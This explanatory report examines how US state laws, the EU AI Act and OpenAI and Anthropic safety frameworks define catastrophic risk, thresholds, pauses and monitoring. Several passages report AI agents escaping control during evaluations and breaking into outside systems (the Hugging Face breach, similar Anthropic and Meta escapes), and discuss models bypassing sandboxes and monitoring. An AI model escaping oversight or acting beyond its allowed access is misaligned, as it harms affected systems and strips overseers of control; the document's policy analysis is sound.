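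OpenAI has a separate policy for complying with the laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the statutory figures of 50 people and $1 billion. An attack that killed 500 people would be large enough to count under this policy but too small to be "severe harm" under the other one. OpenAI acknowledges that the two policies may define catastrophic risk differently.

The governance framework also refers to "greater than 50 fatalities", omitting serious injuries. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) made the same omission in its synopsis of the bill. An attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 200 would meet the statutory threshold but not the shortened one. OpenAI's omission is probably loose drafting, since its framework adopts the statutory meaning elsewhere. None of the three states defines "serious injury", so it's unclear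 whether an injury requiring a week in hospital would count.

The EU AI Act sets no minimum number of people harmed or amount of money lost. Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a "significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale. This can include harms that can't be counted in deaths or dollars. OpenAI's governance framework, which also covers EU law, lists election interference as an example. A model could swing an election without killing anyone or destroying property, and that harm would not meet the states' definition.

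| Definition | People | Money | Single incident? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic risk" in California, New York and Illinois | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes | AGORA, New York State Assembly, Illinois General Assembly |
| "Systemic risk" in OpenAI's governance framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes, for these figures | OpenAI |
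| "Severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Not stated | OpenAI |
| "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act | No figure | No figure | Not required | Article 3 of the Act |

California's figures changed across bills and drafts. The vetoed SB 1047 covered "mass casualties" (with no number given), damage of at least $500 million, or other harms of comparable severity. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.

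### A $3 billion cyberattack

Suppose an AI agent finds a flaw in a widely used accounting program and attacks 600 firms over three weeks, with nobody supervising it. The attack costs the firms and their shareholders $3 billion. SB 53's threshold is $1 billion, but only damage to property or loss of it counts, so the attack may not meet the threshold.

| Loss | Amount | Does it count under SB 53? |
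|---|---|---|
| Stolen money and ransom payments | $0.3 billion | Probably |
| Destroyed data and equipment | $0.5 billion | Probably, because "property" can be intangible |
| Sales lost while systems were down | $1.4 billion | Unclear |
| Fall in the firms' share prices | $0.8 billion | No |

California expressly excludes "the loss of value of equity", as do New York and the Illinois General Assembly's bill. The result therefore depends on whether lost sales count, because the total is $2.2 billion with them but only $0.8 billion without them, which is too little. Excluding them seems the more natural reading, since a firm doesn't own the orders it expects to receive next week, though a lawyer could argue that a signed contract is intangible property. The earlier version of SB 53 referred to "damage to rights in money or property", which might have made lost income easier to include. OpenAI's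 "economic damage" clearly includes it.

Even $2.2 billion is enough only if the 600 break-ins count as a single incident. Taken separately, they average less than $4 million each. None of the three states explains whether a shared cause, target, time period or plan makes several incidents one.

The Hugging Face breach shows why incidents are difficult to count. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part, and KQED reported more than 17,000 automated actions. Hardly anyone would count each agent or action as a separate incident. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, also alleges similar attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government health records. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80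 times during testing. The alleged attacks had different targets, but the way OpenAI tested its models may have caused them all.

A common cause seems the best test of whether harms count as one incident in a law about catastrophes, because one failure can cause many smaller harms that add up to a great deal of damage. If each target were a separate incident, a model could cause 40 attacks that killed 30 people each, or 1,200 in total, and no incident would meet the threshold. SB 1047 dealt with part of this problem by covering a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure. SB 53 has no such phrase, so a developer could argue that each attack should be counted separately.

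Human involvement could matter more than either of these questions. Suppose a criminal gang had chosen the 600 targets and approved each step. The model's conduct would not fit the cyberattack category, because humans would have supervised it. The model would not have evaded its user's control either, because it would have done what the user wanted. If the gang had bypassed the developer's safeguards, the state could argue that the model evaded the developer's control, but it would be more natural to say that the gang did. The same $3 billion attack could therefore fall outside the definition because people directed it. For biological weapons, by contrast, expert-level help to a human attacker is enough.

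The EU's definition would not require anyone to separate lost sales from lost property, count the incidents or ask whether a human was in charge. But if only 20 of the firms were European, with combined losses of $100 million, regulators might disagree about whether the impact on the Union market was significant. A developer could also argue that the risk was not specific to the most capable models, because an older model could have found the same flaw.

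### What "materially contribute" and "foreseeable" require

Suppose a group of attackers had a 50% chance of success with a model and would have had a 40% chance without it. They succeed and kill 200 people. About 40 of every 50 such successful attacks would have succeeded anyway, so there is only about a one in five chance that this one would have failed without the model. The developer probably did not "materially contribute" if the term means that the attack would have failed without the model, but it may have if the term means that the model did a substantial part of the work, even though the attackers could have managed alone.

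The word "contribute" fits the second reading better, since several people can contribute to something that any one of them could have done alone. New York's original wording was apparently stricter. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* summarises it as harm "caused or materially enabled" by a model's behaviour or misuse, among other things, and enabling something usually means making it possible. But New York's amended law preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible. It doesn't specify how large that other role must be before the developer's contribution stops being material.

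It is also unclear whether the 50 people must be additional victims. If an attack would have killed 40 people without the model and killed 60 with it, the total is above the threshold but the model added only 20 deaths. The statute's wording seems to favour counting everyone harmed, because it requires only that the developer contributed to their deaths. A measure of uplift would count only the 20 additional deaths.

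All three states also exclude harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it. This exclusion matters for companies that build products on someone else's model, but it doesn't clarify the main definition because it depends on the same undefined phrase.

"Foreseeable" leaves open who must foresee the harm and in how much detail. In the complaint, the California Attorney General calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. The title page cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. Even if a court agrees, SB 53's definition would require foreseeing $1 billion in damage, not just a break-in.

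The EU uses the phrase "reasonably foreseeable", which suggests a standard based on what a careful developer would have expected. The state laws omit "reasonably". A court would probably interpret them as if they included it, because otherwise a company could reduce its duties by testing less and so foreseeing less.

### When the information was already public

All three states have an exclusion for publicly accessible information, but it does not cover a model's conduct. If an agent uses a published flaw to break into 600 firms, the exclusion should not apply, because the damage comes from the break-ins. The exclusion probably does apply if the model only explains the flaw to a person.

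The exclusion is harder to apply when a model's output mixes public and non-public information. Suppose a model gives someone a ten-step plan for making a weapon, and nine of the steps are in textbooks. The risk from the tenth step still counts, but that step may be useless without the other nine, and the statutes have no rule for dividing the risk between them. They also don't specify whether "publicly accessible" includes material on criminal forums or behind a paywall.

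Another chatbot doesn't count as a public source, but if someone posts its answer on a public website, a developer could argue that the website is now the source. A regulator could reply that the chatbot is still the source. If the developer is right, each leak of dangerous information from one model makes it easier for the next model's developer to claim the exclusion. The regulator's reading avoids that, but is hard to apply when nobody can tell whether a person or a model wrote the page.

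### The missing probability

These figures all describe an outcome, but most of the duties apply before any harm has occurred. A developer preparing a risk assessment has to judge how likely the outcome is, and the state definitions require only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

Compare a model that has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing 1,000 deaths in a single incident with one that has a one in ten chance of causing 10. The expected toll is the same for both, at one death a year:

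0.001 × 1,000 = 0.1 × 10 = 1

Only the first model could cause a harm large enough to meet the definition. The second would fall short even if its accident were certain to happen every year, although its expected toll would then be ten times as high. One reason to treat large disasters separately is that they can overwhelm hospitals and governments in a way that ten deaths do not. But even the first model poses a catastrophic risk only if a one in a thousand chance counts as "material", which it would not if "material" started at 1%.

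The period also matters, because a yearly chance of one in a thousand comes to about 0.5% over five years. If a company has ten such models and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes the disaster is about 1% a year. The definition refers to "a frontier model", which suggests assessing each model separately, so a company could stay below its cutoff for every model while its total risk kept growing.

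OpenAI states in its governance framework that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", it will not deploy a model without more safeguards. OpenAI doesn't say what probability is acceptable, so an outsider can't tell whether it would accept a 1% chance of 50 deaths or only a chance of one in a million.

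Even after people have died, the probability of a catastrophe can affect whether a developer must report the deaths under SB 53. One kind of reportable incident is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Suppose a model helps with an attack that could have killed 1,000 people but kills three. Readers could disagree about whether the risk materialised, because the attack caused harm but not a catastrophe. Conversely, if 60 people died in a way that nobody could have foreseen, the developer could argue that there had been no catastrophic risk to materialise, though it might still have to report the deaths under another heading, such as loss of control.

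### Why legislators leave these terms open

A legislature has reasons not to write a probability into the law. Without long failure records, nobody can distinguish a one in 10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe from a one in 100,000 chance, so a numerical limit could make the law treat a guess as fact. A company could also choose assumptions that bring its estimate below the limit. A word like "material" lets a court consider how the company reached its estimate, and the word's meaning can change as evidence improves.

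Under these laws, the developer is the first to choose a tolerable probability. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. Two developers might therefore both comply even if one treats a chance of one in 100 as material and the other a chance of one in 100,000.

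The penalties could discourage companies from setting strict limits, because a promise with a loose limit, or with no number, is legally safer. A company that promises to keep the risk below one in 100,000 and lets it reach one in 10,000 has broken its own framework and could be fined up to $1 million. A company that promised only to stay below one in 100 could let the risk reach one in 1,000, ten times higher, without breaking its promise.

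The office that administers New York's law can adopt regulations to implement it, and these could narrow the range. California's annual review covers the definitions of a frontier model and its developers but not the definition of catastrophic risk. A more exact meaning of "material" in California would probably have to come from a new statute or a court, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case for civil penalties.

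## Who decides when the evidence is unclear, and can the threshold be moved?

A developer that writes its own threshold usually also runs the tests and decides what the results mean. When the results are unclear, the decision depends on whether safeguards apply by default until the evidence rules out a dangerous capability, or only once the evidence shows that the model has one.

Suppose two companies agree that there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If the first adds safeguards only when it is at least 90% sure, it would release the model without them. If the second adds safeguards unless the chance is below 5%, it would include them. The companies would make different decisions about any model they thought had between a 5% and 90% chance of having crossed the threshold, even if they agreed about all the evidence.

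Requiring a company to rule out a dangerous capability is safer when the possible harm is catastrophic, because unnecessary safeguards mostly cost money and block some legitimate users. It also gives companies a reason to test. If safeguards apply only after someone has shown that a model has the capability, a company can avoid them by testing less thoroughly. But the requirement is useful only if the tests can show that a model lacks the capability. Once models score near the maximum, the company can't rule the capability out, and every new model gets the stricter safeguards whether it is dangerous or not.

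### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic's policy required it to apply the next level of safeguards to a model unless it had determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" the relevant capability threshold. All its earlier models had been at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which included training models to refuse dangerous weapons requests and guarding against opportunistic theft of their weights (parameters). Safeguards at the next level, ASL-3, have to withstand sophisticated attackers, though not states.

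Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards without determining that the model needed them. The company's trial of written plans for acquiring biological weapons was part of the evidence, and it made it hard to argue that the model was far below the threshold.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun preparing the safeguards when its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require them. Without that preparation, Anthropic would have had to delay Opus 4 or find a reason to think it was safely below the threshold. A company in that position has a strong incentive to interpret unclear results favourably, and the phrase "sufficiently far below" the threshold is vague enough to allow this.

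The precautionary label also raised a question about Anthropic's 2023 commitment to define the next level, ASL-4, before going ahead with an ASL-3 model. A reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had, and whether the company had technically kept its commitment. If a promise takes effect only when a model "reaches" a level, a company could delay it indefinitely by calling every classification provisional.

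### OpenAI's precautionary "High" ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rule. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and can find that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for more research. OpenAI bases the finding on "holistic judgment", and its leadership makes the final decision.

OpenAI has often given models the higher rating when it couldn't rule the capability out. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The High threshold requires a model to remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company could not be certain the model had this ability.

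OpenAI relied mainly on three tests:

- On professional-level hacking puzzles, GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.
- On a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, it scored 90%, compared with 87%.
- In simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, compared with eight. A scenario counted as completed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

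GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's preset score on all three tests. OpenAI considered passing them necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and were tidier than real ones.

GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, which OpenAI measured with the web application test. That test had 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so the difference between 87% and 90% is about three attempts out of 102. If OpenAI's rating depended on this score, chance could easily have changed the rating.

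Other evidence suggested that the model was less capable. Irregular, a security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks and did slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex at researching and exploiting vulnerabilities. Under the opposite default, OpenAI could reasonably have released the model without the High rating. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless called it the company's first model that "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

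In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI writes that "out of an abundance of caution" it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. This statement doesn't commit the company to doing the same in the future.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The High rating led to a dispute about OpenAI's own use of the model. The Preparedness Framework requires protection against misuse by outsiders and against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. In the table of rules for High cybersecurity capability, one column describes the risk that a model able to bypass sandboxes and monitoring might compromise OpenAI's ability to track all other risks. It describes this risk as arising "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The next column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment"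 for "large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that, according to the watchdog, a High rating alone required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. In the system card, the company had already called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it.

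OpenAI's reading fits the table's layout, in which the safeguards address the risks in the neighbouring column and the misalignment risk is described as arising together with autonomy. But other parts of the framework support the Midas Project's reading. The entry on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model has High capability in any tracked category. It also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims a company can make in such a report. This suggests that OpenAI was supposed to argue in the report that the model lacked autonomy, and could not skip the report for that reason.

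The Midas Project's reading therefore fits the text better, though OpenAI may well have intended its own. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. But in April 2025, before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* treated it as slightly ambiguous, summarising the rule much as the Midas Project later did but adding "probably".

OpenAI also used opposite defaults for unclear evidence about the two capabilities. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of capability, but it did not require the misalignment safeguards because the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy. If OpenAI had also had to rule out long-range autonomy, it would have needed much stronger evidence to avoid the safeguards, even on its own reading of the clause.

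That evidence was not available. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

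The card's evidence is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers found that the model kept making progress after tens of hours of work. But the model failed all of Irregular's multi-stage challenges, which suggests that it could not yet run a long attack by itself. These results don't settle whether it met the definition, which doesn't specify how long the sequence must be or how often the model must succeed.

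OpenAI was monitoring internal use of the model only after the fact. It conceded that such monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report because it could not prevent harm. But OpenAI thought the monitoring suggested that the model had a low propensity for misalignment, which is one of the arguments the framework allows in such a report.

The California Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating, and no public ruling seems to have settled whether OpenAI broke its promise. The governance framework that OpenAI published three months later omits the disputed clause, which avoids a repeat of the dispute under that document.

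### Astra and the promise to halt

The framework makes a stricter promise for models that reach its Critical level. OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This clause first became relevant in August 2026.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, but let other work continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that many tasks and the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run were still on hold as of 18 August. OpenAI had separately paused some training for two weeks in response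 to the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had in fact reached the Critical level. Experts had watched it find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combine them into an attack that took control of the computer. OpenAI also judged its new safeguards sufficient for release, and its *Safety overview* later described Astra as the company's most capable broadly deployed model.

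OpenAI slowed its work considerably, at what it called "great cost", but whether it kept its promise to halt depends on when the promise took effect. If the promise took effect when OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level, the company should have halted development on 7 August unless it had already specified the required standard. If it took effect only when OpenAI was convinced that the level had been reached, the company had new safeguards in place by then. The framework doesn't require anyone outside OpenAI to see or approve the standard, so the company could end a halt by writing one.

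In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after it could no longer rule out that a model had reached that level, OpenAI had still not made the planned update.

### Changing the text

Companies can also change a threshold or the safeguards attached to it. About a week before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which had counted employees among the people who might steal a model's weights. The revised standard excluded sophisticated insiders, including employees who already had access to the systems that process the weights.

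Anthropic may have learned while preparing the safeguards that it could not yet stop such insiders, since some employees need access to do their jobs. A standard that no company can meet is not much use. But the change also made the standard easier to meet just before it first applied, and that may have been part of the reason for it.

The table lists some other revisions and the reasons the companies gave for them.

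| Company and date | Before | After | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Model autonomy was a tracked category | Only self-improvement stayed in the tracked categories; long-range autonomy became a research category | Ideas about how autonomy could cause harm were not mature enough |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion was a tracked category | Other company policies cover it | It did not meet the criteria for severe harm and needed society-wide solutions |
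| OpenAI, February 2026 | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability | The same safeguards, but only if the model also has long-range autonomy | The earlier wording was ambiguous |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A commitment to pause training if safeguards fell behind the model's capabilities | Any pause depends partly on what competitors do | If one company stopped alone, less careful developers could take the lead |

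The first revision contributed to the Codex dispute. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised a "sharper focus" on specific risks, and it was reasonable not to set a threshold for something the company couldn't measure. But OpenAI kept long-range autonomy in the rule for cybersecurity, so ten months later a safeguard depended on a capability for which the company had no threshold or reliable test.

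The timing of a revision alone is weak evidence of a company's motives. Companies learn most about a threshold when a model approaches it, so honest corrections and convenient ones will often come at the same time. A revision is easier to defend if it also makes some requirements stricter, or if the company would have passed under the old wording. Anthropic's revisions to its AI research threshold partly meet the first condition, because they leave less room for interpretation by stating an explicit cost limit and baseline. The revision to its threshold for known biological weapons does not, because it removed the baseline, budget and time limit.

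The strongest argument for Anthropic's change to its pause commitment is that a unilateral pause might not reduce the total risk. This objection was foreseeable when the company made the commitment in 2023. By 2026, Anthropic had much more to lose by pausing, and competitors were closer to building equally dangerous models. The competitors' progress is a legitimate reason to reconsider, but a promise to pause is valuable mainly if it still applies when the company has a lot to lose by pausing.

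### Relaxing safeguards because a rival has none

OpenAI's framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the reduction publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

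OpenAI's safeguards can still prevent harm when a rival's model is poorly protected. Suppose 1,000 people seek help with an attack and try the rival's model first. Its safeguards stop 500 of them, who then try OpenAI's model. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of those 500, five more people get help. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards to stop only 60%, 200 more do. OpenAI's safeguards would still be stronger than the rival's, but the total number of people who get help would rise from 505 to 700. This assumes that the two models' safeguards fail independently. If the same people could get past both, relaxing OpenAI's safeguards would matter much less.

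The condition about overall risk should prevent such a change, but OpenAI itself would estimate the effect of its decision to relax. OpenAI gives no number for "meaningfully" here either.

A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decision less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, and this part of the framework does not require a public announcement. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards from the start because of a competitor's model, without ever formally relaxing them.

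### When is a new test due?

A threshold has no effect if nobody tests the model. Early safety frameworks often used effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods, to decide when to test. If a new method needs half as many operations for the same result, each operation counts as two. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's figure was four times and Google's was six.

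These multiples are less exact than they look because the developer has to estimate how much better methods have improved training efficiency. Suppose a new model used three times as much training compute as the last one Anthropic had fully tested. If training had become 1.2 times as efficient, the model's effective compute would be 3.6 times as high and it would not need a full test. If training had become 1.5 times as efficient, its effective compute would be 4.5 times as high and it would need one. Two careful teams' estimates of the efficiency gain could easily differ by that much.

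Whether a model crosses a threshold can also depend on which earlier model it is compared with. Three updates that each multiply effective compute by 1.8 increase it nearly sixfold in total, but a fourfold rule would never apply if the company compared each update only with the previous one. Anthropic's October 2024 policy avoided this by measuring from the last full assessment. It also required a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated, which covers gains that involve little additional training compute.

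OpenAI's 2025 framework has no such multiple. It applies to every frontier model the company plans to release and to internal agents that bring a "substantial increase in the capability frontier". It also covers minor updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but a company often has to test a model to find out whether it has had such an increase. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

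Under the governance framework, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety report for its most capable models covered by EU law. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The third exception saves OpenAI from updating a report that would soon be out of date. The framework does not specify what happens if the new model is late, so the old one could stay in use without an updated report.

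### Does internal use count as deployment?

"Deployment" usually suggests a public release, but some of the most serious risks arise earlier. OpenAI's misuse safeguards apply before external deployment, whereas its misalignment safeguards for cybersecurity apply to large-scale internal deployment. The company doesn't define "large-scale", which could reasonably be measured by the number of employees, agents or tokens. These measures can give very different results, because a single researcher can now run hundreds of agents.

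OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that caused problems even in limited internal use. The model, trained for long-running tasks, failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. If the rule applied only to large-scale use, it might not have covered this model.

The Hugging Face breach is even harder to classify because the agents were in an evaluation. Testing a model usually means something a company does before deploying it, but these agents reached real computers inside and outside OpenAI. The Next Web reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later.

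Since the breach, OpenAI has relied less on the word. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models of "Sol capability or higher", meaning at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools. Tool use is a better test of when a model could do damage because it depends on what the model can reach. But monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers, so OpenAI has a financial reason to judge a model slightly less capable than Sol.

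SB 53 treats deployment as making a model available to someone outside the company, but it also requires large developers to cover risks from internal use in their frameworks. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use "in some cases", for risks from models that circumvent oversight. The statute names that risk only as an example, so OpenAI's coverage seems narrower than the law's.

### When a company is answerable for its own framework

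SB 53 legally requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Anthropic endorsed the law partly because it preserves flexibility in how developers implement safety measures. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law less favorably, saying it requires developers to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and communicate honestly about it.

The main legal change is that the company no longer makes the final decision about what its framework means. In the Codex dispute, OpenAI could explain what it had intended, but a court would start with what OpenAI had published. The court might give some weight to the explanation, but less if it first appeared when the model was released.

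If OpenAI's note in the system card only clarified the clause, SB 53's duty to publish and justify material changes might not have applied. If the note changed the clause, OpenAI would have had to publish a revised framework. It would also have had to follow the old wording until the change took effect, since otherwise a company could break a promise and amend it afterwards.

OpenAI has since separated its legal commitments from its broader ones. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach, which includes practices the law doesn't require, and uses the governance framework for "specific regulatory obligations". The governance framework repeats the descriptions of High and Critical cybersecurity capability almost word for word, as Tiers 2 and 3, but omits the promise to halt development. A future breach of that promise would therefore be harder to challenge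 under SB 53. The Attorney General could argue that the Preparedness Framework still counts because the governance framework refers to it, or that OpenAI had made a misleading statement about its safety practices.

Legal duties can also make a framework broader. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025 but brought it back in the governance framework as "harmful manipulation" because that document also has to satisfy EU rules. OpenAI describes its approach to the risk as "exploratory" and sets no threshold for it.

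*Trust but Verify* describes the bargain behind SB 53, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. Among other things, California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. An official can check whether OpenAI ran a test or published a report, but someone would have to define "long-range autonomy" before an official could check whether a model had it.

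Regulators may also hold commitments that companies did not write alone. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that attorneys general secured promises from OpenAI about the kind of testing and supervision decisions that preceded the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI can revise its framework whenever it likes, but it would presumably need the attorneys general to agree before it changed those promises. Illinois will add independent audits, so an auditor who finds an ambiguous clause like the one in the Codex dispute will have to interpret it before deciding whether the company complied.

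## Which measure could limit the pace of AI development?

Most of the thresholds described so far trigger duties such as testing or reporting, and a company can keep developing its models while it carries them out. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project takes pacing to mean controlling when companies develop AIs above a specified capability level. Leicht (2026) objected in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means" or how it would work in practice.

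Limiting the pace of AI development requires a measure of how far development has gone. In November and December 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic and two outside researchers each proposed one.

### OpenAI's proposal to use loss

A pretrained model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss depends on the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next:

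loss = −(average of ln p), and perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. The loss is their average, 1.39, and the perplexity is e^1.39, or about 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

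In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most AI methods only harness the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict a very large body of text. On this view, progress in prediction is the main thing to track. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for this since GPT-3.5, although they help competitors judge where the company stands. He also proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a milestone.

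For example, a company might set a limit at a loss of 0.80 and promise not to train past it until its monitors caught 99% of planted sabotage attempts. Both numbers are invented, and the second would need to be defined as carefully as the first. Someone would have to decide how subtle the planted attempts should be and which model should make them.

Loss has two advantages over training compute as a limit. First, it falls when a company finds a more efficient method as well as when it uses more chips, so it would reflect the kind of progress that has let Anthropic train frontier models with less than 10^26 operations. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a personal capacity, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase. Second, a developer can measure loss during pretraining and so stop a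 run before it crosses the limit.

### Sevenfold faster since February

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for METR. The data cover 13 models, which OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code that it had held out of training. From 2022 to early 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After a break in the trend in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The calculation leaves out an unreleased internal model that also appears on OpenAI's chart.

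If the current loss is 0.90 and the limit is 0.80, a company would reach the limit in about four and a half years at the old rate but in under eight months at the new one. A limit that looked generous in 2025 could therefore take effect before anyone had developed the monitoring that was supposed to come first.

Part of the acceleration may come from how OpenAI measured loss. Toby Ord, a philosopher, was concerned that the shape of the curve was an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve, but also reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Suppose the negative logarithms for a passage add up to 90. If the tokenizer splits the passage into 100 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90, but if it splits the passage into 90 longer tokens, the loss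 per token is 1.00, even though the model has predicted the passage equally well.

OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer one has about twice as large a vocabulary, so it tends to split text into fewer, longer tokens. Without a correction, GPT-4o and later models would look worse than they should compared with GPT-4. The decline before 2026 would look too slow, and the true acceleration would be less than sevenfold.

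The acceleration could also be real without being a new trend. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) criticised METR for leaving out what gw considers the default explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's explanation, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then used computing power it could not exploit before.

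If gw is right, loss should fall more slowly once the backlog runs out, and the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the rate since February. METR's two rates average about 0.047 a year from late 2022 to November 2026, roughly double the early rate but less than a third of the recent one. If AI has instead made pretraining research faster, there is no reason to expect a slowdown. The backlog explanation fits the timing well and requires no new cause, though gw does not claim to have proved it.

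METR has since addressed the separate question of why loss broke from its trend in 2026 when capability indices did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR's researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token without reasoning first, whereas an index score also depends on how well the model uses a long chain of reasoning, so the two need not improve together. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

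Outsiders could test these explanations with more data. Losses for the same 13 models on other kinds of text, measured per character instead of per token, would show whether the break depends on OpenAI's code or its tokenizer. Each model's training compute would show how much of the improvement came from larger runs.

### What loss leaves out

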